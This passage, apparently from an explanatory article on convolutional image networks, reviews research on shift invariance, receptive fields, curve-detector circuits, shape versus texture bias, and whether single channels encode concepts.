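For a convolution with a stride of 2, the network applies the filter at every position, then applies ReLU and the blur, and keeps every second value. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image. On ImageNet, the consistency of a ResNet-50 rose from 89.2% to 90.9% with the blur filter above, and to 91.3% with the wider filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points.

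Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0% with the wider filter, although Zhang had expected that blurring might lower it by removing information. It rose in every other ImageNet network he tested. The additional computation is small. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, taking the maximum at every position and applying the widest blur added 12.3% to the running time.

Zhang also tested a U-Net that draws the front of a building from a map of its windows and doors. In the original network, shifting the map sideways changed the number of bars in a window. Blurring in the layers that shrink and enlarge the grid made the output more stable. With the blur filter [1, 2, 1]/4, the similarity between aligned drawings from shifted and unshifted maps rose from 29.0 to 30.8 decibels, which means the typical difference fell from about 3.5% to 2.9% of the brightness range. A wider blur raised the similarity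 to 34.4 decibels, but the drawings lost detail.

Blurring doesn't make a network fully invariant, because the next ReLU can undo its effect. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from each value in the example and applies ReLU. The original row gives [0, 0.25, 0, 0.25] and the shifted one gives [0, 0, 0, 0], so the averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with small photographs on a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction about 15% of the time.

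### Choosing the same values whatever the shift

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, propose adaptive polyphase sampling, which needs no blur. A stride of 2 can keep either the values at even positions or those at odd positions. When the image moves by one pixel, these two sets swap places, but their values stay the same. An ordinary network always keeps the same positions, so it gets different values after the move. Adaptive polyphase sampling instead compares the two sets and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares.

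In the example, the map of maximums for the original row splits into [0, 1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1]. Their sums of squares are 2 and 4, so the layer keeps [1, 1, 1, 1]. The shifted row gives [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 1, 0], and the layer again keeps [1, 1, 1, 1]. In two dimensions there are four sets, and the layer selects one for all channels together. The outputs for the original and shifted inputs are identical apart from a possible shift, and they remain so after ReLU. With global average pooling at the end, the class scores don't change.

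The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the first test, the images and the padding wrapped around at the edges. In the second, the networks used ordinary zero padding, and Chaman and Dokmanić shifted each image by surrounding it with zeros and cropping a random 32 × 32 square. The accuracy figures are for the networks with wrap-around padding, tested on unshifted images.

| Downsampling | Consistency, wrapped around | Consistency, ordinary borders | Accuracy |
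|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.88% | 90.81% | 91.96% |
| Blur, 5 × 5 | 98.19% | 95.13% | 94.28% |
| Adaptive polyphase | 100% | 95.12% | 93.97% |
| Adaptive polyphase and blur | 100% | 96.25% | 94.48% |

The guarantee of 100% consistency holds only for images that wrap around. It comes from the architecture, so even an untrained network has it. With ordinary borders, the shifted images differ slightly at the edges, and these differences spread through the network. In the test with ordinary borders, adaptive sampling without a blur was no more consistent than blurring alone. On ImageNet, with wrapped-around images, it raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%.

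The method has no weights to train, but the layer before it must compute every position, including the three quarters that the method discards. Two sets can also tie on their sum of squares. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined the method with blurring, this happened for between two and ten of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the sum of squares with a rule that the network learns. It argues that invariance alone does not make a downsampling rule good, since a network that always outputs zero is also invariant.

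In a U-Net, the output has to move with the image, but adaptive sampling can hide the movement. Both rows in the example give [1, 1, 1, 1], so the coarse grid no longer shows that the second row has moved by one pixel. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) explains that the sampling layer's output shifts with the input, but by an amount that depends on which set the layer selected. The paper adds a matching step that enlarges the grid. If this step returns the values to their original positions, the final output moves by the right distance.

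### Fractions of a pixel and vision transformers

Adaptive sampling works only if the shifted image contains the same values as the original. A half-pixel shift changes those values, because each new pixel is a mixture of old ones. To be consistent under such shifts, the network has to avoid aliasing everywhere, including in its nonlinear functions.

An alias-free activation interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, applies the nonlinear function there, and then removes the frequencies too high for the original grid to represent before returning to it. The finer grid can represent some of the high frequencies that the function creates, so fewer of them are aliased.

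For ReLU this is only an approximation, because its sharp corners contain waves that are too fast for the finer grid as well. A polynomial can be handled exactly. Squaring a wave, for instance, produces a constant and a wave that is twice as fast:

cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t)

A grid twice as fine can therefore represent the result. In earlier work, Michaeli, Soudry and a colleague used polynomials this way to build convolutional networks that are exactly consistent under fractional shifts, as long as the image wraps around.

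Michaeli and Soudry have since applied the idea to vision transformers, which are more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks. A transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels in effect applies a convolution with a stride of 16, so moving the image by one pixel changes the content of every patch. It usually also adds a code for each patch's position, so even a shift by a whole patch changes its input. Ordinary attention, the step in which patches exchange information, adds another nonlinear function that breaks equivariance to shifts of less than a patch.

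Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT, a transformer that already contains some convolutional layers and uses an unusual form of attention. For each pair of channels, it multiplies the two values at every position and adds up the products over the whole image. These sums don't change when the image moves, for the same reason that a global average doesn't. They determine how the channels are mixed at each position, so the layer works like a 1 × 1 filter whose weights depend on the image. Michaeli and Soudry removed the position codes, replaced the layer normalisation and made the strides and activations alias-free. Polynomial activations lowered the accuracy considerably, so they kept GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, although this left a small inconsistency.

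They trained three versions on ImageNet. The worst-case column gives the percentage of images that each version labelled correctly at every shift of up to six whole pixels in each direction.

| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
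| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is almost perfectly consistent under both kinds of shift and loses hardly any accuracy, but it takes seven times as long to train as the standard version. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slower training mainly to the filtering steps, which use Fourier transforms that graphics cards don't yet run efficiently.

All the shifts in this table wrap around, and the half-pixel ones use an ideal interpolation that assumes the image repeats forever. Cameras don't produce such shifts, so Michaeli and Soudry also moved a cropping window across the photograph, which brought new content into view on one side, and tried a simpler interpolation. There is no guarantee for either case, but the alias-free network was still more robust than the other two versions and three other transformers. Among these, a plain vision transformer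 did worst with the moving window but surprisingly well with fractional shifts.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for convolutional networks, because the studies use different networks and different ranges of shifts. They show that the older repairs also work in transformers, and that a transformer with high accuracy can still be quite sensitive to small shifts.

### Invariance learned from data

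A network can also learn from its training images to ignore position. Developers commonly encourage this with data augmentation, training on shifted and rescaled copies of the images. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, random shifts during training raised the consistency of an ordinary VGG from 88.1% to 96.6%. Adding the widest blur raised consistency to 98.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%.

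However, the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had also been trained on randomly placed crops, and one-pixel shifts still changed their predictions. Azulay and Weiss suggest that the networks had learned to be invariant only for images similar to the training images, since training does not require invariance for others. Photographers tend to choose similar views of an object. For example, almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet show the dog's face from close up, in the centre of the picture. A network can fit these images without learning to handle changes in the position of a small terrier near the edge.

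To test this, they used the values in a late layer of ResNet-50 to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the top prediction for the photographs most similar to training images, but it changed the prediction nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones. The photograph's size had a comparable effect. The prediction changed about 10% of the time when the photograph on the black background was about as large as the training images, compared with roughly 30% for the more modern networks when it was less than half that size.

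Chaman and Dokmanić found the same limit when they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. Consistency fell from 97.84% to 84.94% for a network trained with random shifts and from 98.19% to 89.21% for one with blurring, but stayed at 100% for the networks with adaptive sampling. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, however, and all four networks labelled fewer than half of the upside-down images correctly.

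The most direct way to get invariance for every image is to remove the strides, as in the CIFAR-10 network without downsampling described earlier. Azulay and Weiss found that such a network stays invariant even for small images on a black background, which are unlike its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same network with strides. But removing the strides takes much more computation for larger images. Zhang estimates that keeping the full grid in a VGG network multiplies the computation by 4 in the second block of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

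Full invariance isn't always desirable, either, because photographs have typical layouts. Kayhan and van Gemert think a network should use position when position truly separates the classes. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance could reduce accuracy on datasets where photographers place objects in predictable ways.

Border information can help a network recognise objects even when they may appear anywhere in the image. Islam and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions in a 13 × 13 grid on a white background. A ResNet-18 classified 79.7% of them correctly with zero padding but only 24.9% without it. Resizing may explain part of this gap, because they had to resize feature maps inside the unpadded network so that its layers fit together. On a black background, where the empty cells have the same effect as zero padding, removing the padding reduced accuracy only from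 81.7% to 78.8%.

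## How layers build up from edges to objects

A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer covers nine pixels, which is enough to detect an edge but not an ear. Units in later layers can respond to larger patterns because each of their inputs already depends on a patch of the image. In the usual account, early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts such as eyes and wheels, and late layers detect whole objects. Good evidence supports the first two steps, but researchers still disagree about whether late layers detect whole objects.

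### How the receptive field grows

The receptive field of a value is the part of the original image that can affect it. To calculate its width, we need two numbers for each layer. One is r, the width of the receptive field in pixels. The other is j, the distance in original pixels between neighbouring positions of the layer's grid. For the image itself, both are 1. A layer whose filter or pooling window has width k and stride s changes them as follows:

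new r = r + (k − 1) × j

new j = j × s

The window covers k neighbouring values. The first has a receptive field of r pixels, and each of the other k − 1 extends this by j pixels. For the small CIFAR-10 classifier, up to its third convolution, this gives:

| Layer | k | s | Receptive field r | Distance j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | | | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 filter | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 | 2 |
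| 3 × 3 filter | 3 | 1 | 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 8 + 1 × 2 = 10 | 4 |
| 3 × 3 filter | 3 | 1 | 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 | 4 |

All three filters have the same size, but the first adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, the second 4 and the third 8, because each pooling layer doubles j, the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units. Without pooling, the receptive field after three 3 × 3 filters would be only 7 pixels wide. In VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers, the same calculation gives a width of 212 pixels after the last pooling layer, almost the full width of a 224-pixel photograph.

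### Why the centre of the receptive field matters most

A value's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect it, but most of the influence comes from pixels near the centre. A pixel affects the value through paths with one weight per layer, and central pixels have more of these paths. In a single row of pixels, two layers of filters with three weights each connect five pixels to each output. The outermost pixels have one path each, the next two have two each, and the middle pixel has three.

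For the 18 pixels in the table, the numbers of paths are

1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2, 1

In two dimensions, the path counts for rows and columns multiply, so a pixel in the centre has 81 paths and a pixel in the corner has one. The middle 10 × 10 pixels make up 31% of the receptive field's area but account for 60% of the paths.

The difference grows with depth. With n layers of 3 × 3 filters at stride 1, the receptive field is 2n + 1 pixels wide. The distribution of paths across its width approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of only √(2n/3) pixels. With 24 layers, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide, but in each dimension over 95% of the paths start within 8 pixels of the centre.

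Counting the paths from a pixel to a unit measures the pixel's influence only if all the weights are about equal. Training can strengthen the paths from the edge of the receptive field, and max pooling passes on only the largest value in each window. Still, a unit whose receptive field covers the whole image doesn't necessarily use all of it.

### Early evidence for a hierarchy

The first layer is the easiest to examine because its weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so each filter can be displayed as a small picture. In networks trained on photographs, many of these filters are Gabor filters, which look like striped patches with faded borders and respond to lines or edges at one angle. Others respond to a contrast between two colours.

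The weights of later layers apply to channels rather than colours, so they don't form pictures. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method for tracing a strong activation back through the layers to the pixels that caused it. In a network similar to AlexNet, units in the second layer responded to corners and simple combinations of edges and colours, and units in the third to textures and repeated patterns such as meshes. Units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and units in the fifth to whole objects in various poses. Zeiler and Fergus displayed each unit's strongest activations, which may not be typical of its weaker ones.

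In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, kept them fixed and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, but copying more reduced it progressively. This was partly because the later layers were more specific to the categories they had been trained on. But accuracy also fell when the new network was trained on the same categories as the old one, apparently because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training.

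These experiments show that layers become more specialised with depth, but not how each layer computes its features from the previous layer's.

### How a filter combines earlier channels

A simple example with three input channels shows how a unit can detect a curve. The channels detect a rising line (/), a level line (—) and a falling line (\\). The filter covers three neighbouring positions:

| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
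|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right, which gives a sum of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A valley has the same three lines in the opposite order and gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. A straight level line gives 1. With a bias of −1 and ReLU, the unit outputs 2 for the arch and 0 for the other two. The negative weights lower the sum when a rising or falling line is on the wrong side.

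Researchers have found a more complicated version of this circuit in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examine ten units in a fairly early layer, 3b, that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. The units get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

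A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier curve unit to each later one. If both units respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later unit therefore becomes active when many short pieces of curve lie along a longer one, each pointing in roughly the right direction. If the units respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side of the curve that better matches the earlier unit's orientation.

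These grids slightly simplify the real network. InceptionV1 first reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters and then applies the 5 × 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which leaves out the ReLU between them.

The circuits for different orientations are approximately rotated copies of each other. From one curve unit to the next, the pattern in the grid rotates and different earlier units have positive weights. Cohen and Welling's group convolutions enforce this kind of symmetry, but InceptionV1 learned it without that constraint. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also trained a network in which half of the units had 16 rotated copies built in. It too developed curve detectors, although its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it.

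### Testing the curve detectors

A unit that responds to curves could instead be detecting something that often occurs with them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379, one of the ten, show clocks. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the units in several ways.

They began with feature visualisation, which uses gradients to change an image's pixels instead of the network's weights, so that the image activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The results were always curves, even when the method rewarded variety. Since every change to the image was made to increase the unit's activation, this is evidence that curves themselves activate it.

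Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, patches with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and the most negative values before ReLU came from curves in the wrong orientation.

The weak activations are harder to interpret. The unit is active in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the image patches that activated it. Cammarata and colleagues found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed, some of which became visible when they traced the activation back to the previous layer. This is plausible, but the unit could also have some other minor function.

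They also rotated images that activated one of the units. As the images turned, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. The ten units leave some gaps between orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found that combinations of channels encode curve features for several of the missing orientations.

The researchers could test the unit more precisely with drawings, because they could choose the radius, angle and colour of each curve. Some simple drawings activated unit 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations.

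In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of an artificial version by hand, based on their understanding of how the trained units work. When they showed it drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its curve units responded approximately like those of InceptionV1. The handmade network has about 50,000 weights and is less robust to varied colours and textures than the original. The proposed mechanism is therefore sufficient to detect curves, although InceptionV1 may also use many small weights that the explanation leaves out.

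### From curves to heads and cars

InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, so we can follow how they change with depth. In the first two, the units also respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation. In the third layer, 3b, this second response has disappeared, probably because of negative weights from opposing curves. The next layer, 4a, combines curves into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One unit in 4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Using photographs, Cammarata and colleagues found that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They describe 4a as the transition from abstract shapes to objects.

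*Zoom In* also describes a unit in a later layer that detects cars from windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, it has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. A later unit responds to both, so it is invariant to the direction of the head. It doesn't respond equally to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, because the earlier units respond only when the parts are in suitable places. As with the bright and dark stripes in the section on translation invariance, the network discards the direction of the head only after it has used the arrangement of the parts.

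Curve detectors appear in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50 as well as in InceptionV1, but Olah and colleagues call their evidence for such similarities between networks anecdotal. The circuits they describe are also among the clearest they found. Even a correct account of these circuits doesn't show how much the final classification depends on them. For example, a network could contain a head detector that depends on the arrangement of parts and still classify most dogs by their fur.

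### Shape against texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet do rely mainly on texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and recorded which category people and networks chose. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the test has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 images that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. Its score is

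shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias counts only the images for which a network chooses the shape's or the texture's category. If a network chose the shape's category for 15 images, the texture's for 45 and a different one for 40, its shape bias would be 15/60, or 25%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) puts people's preference for shape at about 95%. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of trials.

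In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed how well a network can classify images without using an object's overall shape. Their BagNets are modified ResNets with receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network computes evidence for each category from each patch, then averages it over the image, regardless of where the patches are. According to Doshi and colleagues, the version with 33-pixel patches labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the 9-pixel version labels 41% correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76% in Zhang's tests.

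BagNets largely solve ImageNet using small image patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that ordinary networks do something similar, since training doesn't reward them for using global shape where local evidence is enough.

### What the shape and texture test measures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes several criticisms of the test used by Geirhos and colleagues. The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outlines, and they fill the background as well as the object, so they cover more area than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The test also measures which of two conflicting cues determines a network's answer, and this may differ from what the network needs to classify an ordinary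 photograph.

Other evidence supports part of this criticism. When Doshi and colleagues used a version of the test without background texture, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the networks and the objects' shapes were the same. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also gives examples of images that don't separate the two cues cleanly, and proposes a new benchmark.

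Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the object's overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupts smaller parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 images under these conditions. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy they kept.

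| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

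The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced and almost three quarters with the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the shape of parts) rather than on texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so training must explain most of the difference. The modern version was trained for longer, with stronger regularisation and more varied data augmentation.

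The experiment has weaknesses. Smoothing left about half of the fine detail by the researchers' measure, so the networks may still have used some texture. Shuffling creates artificial edges between pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some networks may also have had an advantage because they were trained on images altered in similar ways. The researchers also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence.

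The results are more compatible with BagNets than the paper's title suggests. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the coarse shuffle produces pieces about 75 pixels wide and the fine one produces pieces about 37 pixels wide. The basic ResNet-50 performs fairly well on shuffled 75-pixel pieces but badly on 37-pixel ones. It therefore seems to need larger patches than a BagNet does, but it relies on their overall arrangement only to a limited extent.

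The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on medical and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour and less on local shape than networks trained on ordinary photographs, and the aerial networks depended most on texture. Relying on texture is reasonable for aerial images because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns.

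### Does the network use the arrangement of parts?

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that can't be solved from local evidence. The two images in each pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, an image generator removes noise step by step from a single set of pieces. At each step, it computes one correction that makes the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that makes the second look more like an elephant, and applies both.

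There are 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network scores only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, so random guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

| Network | Training data | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | labelled photographs | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | labelled photographs | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labelled photographs | 5.5% |
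| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.8% |

A network that only added up evidence from the separate pieces would give both images the same answer and score zero. A network could also use patterns that appear where two pieces meet, but this seems to help little, since BagNets score low even though their patches can cross these borders.

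ResNet-50 does better than the BagNets, so it uses some information about arrangement, but it still fails on five pairs out of six. Some of these failures could be due to the images' unfamiliar, painting-like style. To check what the networks represent, Doshi and colleagues compared the values in each layer for different pairs of images. In every layer of ResNet-50, two images with the same pieces but different animals produced more similar values than two images of the same animal with different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on images with captions, this was true only of the earlier layers. By the last layers, images of the same animal produced more similar values, and sharing pieces no longer affected the similarity.

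For an ordinary ResNet-50, the account of layers building from edges to parts to objects therefore seems right as far as the parts. To recognize an object, the network often adds up evidence from its parts, with limited regard to how they fit together. The car and dog-head circuits show that a convolutional network can learn to use how parts are arranged, but not that it does so for most objects.

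Some popular ways of increasing shape bias don't change this. One is to train a network on images with altered textures, so that texture no longer predicts the category. Doshi and colleagues found that this raised shape bias considerably but hardly improved the anagram score. The network had apparently learned to ignore texture without learning much more about the arrangement of parts.

It is less clear how much of the problem comes from convolution itself. Transformers, which can compare distant patches directly, got all the highest scores. When Doshi and colleagues restricted the middle layers of DINOv2 to comparisons between nearby patches, its score dropped sharply. But a transformer also needs suitable training. The ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs scored far below the SigLIP version, although both label about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Convolutional networks also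 seem able to combine information over longer distances. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes an experiment with AlexNet in which Doshi and colleagues found that such a network can, in principle, join separate edges into a longer contour.

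## Whether one channel or many hold a concept

The car and dog-head circuits consist of units that each seem to detect one thing. If most units were like this, the network would use a local code, and we could read it one channel at a time. Researchers have tested this since 2013, and their early results seemed to conflict. Some found single units no more meaningful than random mixtures of units, while others found them clearly more meaningful. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies decided what a unit detects.

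### Random directions and top-ranked images

A common way to interpret a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. If they all show flowers, it seems to be a flower unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this method works only for units or for any direction, meaning any weighted combination of units. The score of an image x along a direction is

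score = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

where φ₁(x) to φₙ(x) are the values of the layer's n units and v₁ to vₙ are the weights. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Szegedy and colleagues also tried random weights. For each direction, they ranked images that the network had not trained on and looked at those with the highest scores.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for individual units with the top images for random directions, both in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom.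 They concluded that the meaningful information lies in the space of values as a whole rather than in individual units.

The test relies on a person's impression of a few images per direction, which can make a mixed direction look more meaningful than it is. Suppose one unit detects lamps, another detects beds, and a direction gives each a weight of 0.71. A street lamp or a hospital bed alone scores 0.71, but a bedroom with both a lamp and a bed scores 1.41. The top images are then all bedrooms, but the lower-ranked images include a mix of street lamps and hospital beds. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how a direction behaves on the remaining images.

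### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced these impressions with a measurement over a whole dataset. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

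The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the unit exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that belong to both the unit's marks and the concept, and divide by the number that belong to at least one of them. The counts run over the whole dataset.
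5. If the highest of these overlap scores is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels and the label "lamp" also covers 1,000. If 77 pixels overlap, the score is 77/1,923 = 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marks are not lamps. That overlap is still far above chance, which would give only about five shared pixels if 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total.

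The scores of large concepts are also limited. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a poor match. A unit can also score low because it detects something Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues mainly use the method to compare layers and networks, by counting how many distinct concepts have at least one detector. They report that a different threshold changes these counts but not the ranking of the networks.

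### What people see in each layer

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the units in an earlier study. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) is a longer account of the same work and adds a breakdown by type of concept.

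| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| of these, colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| of these, parts and objects | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Human description accepted by a second group | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection's label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

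The percentages refer only to the units in the first row. Colours and textures fall from 96% of these units in the first layer to 18% in the fifth, while parts and objects rise from 4% to 67%. These figures support the account that layers build from simple patterns to parts and objects, and they cover every layer rather than a few selected circuits.

About a quarter of the units in the fifth layer had no description that people accepted. The descriptions came from the top-ranked patches, so the ratings have the same weakness as Szegedy's test. They show that people's descriptions of a unit's strongest responses often match the method's, but not whether the unit also detects something else.

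### Rotating the channels

Network Dissection made it possible to repeat the comparison between units and random directions without relying on top images. If all directions were equally meaningful, replacing the channels with random mixtures of themselves should not change the number of concepts with a detector. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the space defined by the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

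The rotation loses no information. In the example with lamps and beds, let a be the value of the lamp unit and b the value of the bed unit. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = 0.71a + 0.71b

r₂ = −0.71a + 0.71b

Neither r₁ nor r₂ is a lamp detector, but 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂ equals a, so the next layer can recover the lamp unit with suitable weights. The rest of the network can undo the full rotation in the same way, just as a fully connected layer can undo a rotation of its input images, and produce exactly the same outputs as before. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated values by keeping the convolutional layers of a scene classifier fixed and retraining its last three layers from random weights. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

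They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. Their examples also help explain why Szegedy and colleagues came to a different conclusion. After the rotation, the top images for one mixed direction consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

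So single channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, but the networks don't need this to classify images equally well. Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet but barely changed its accuracy, which was 50.5% with it and about 50% without it. The rotation test also doesn't show whether channels are the best directions for finding concepts, because a random mixture of 256 channels is easy to beat. A combination chosen for a particular concept might do much better than any single channel.

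### Learned combinations of channels

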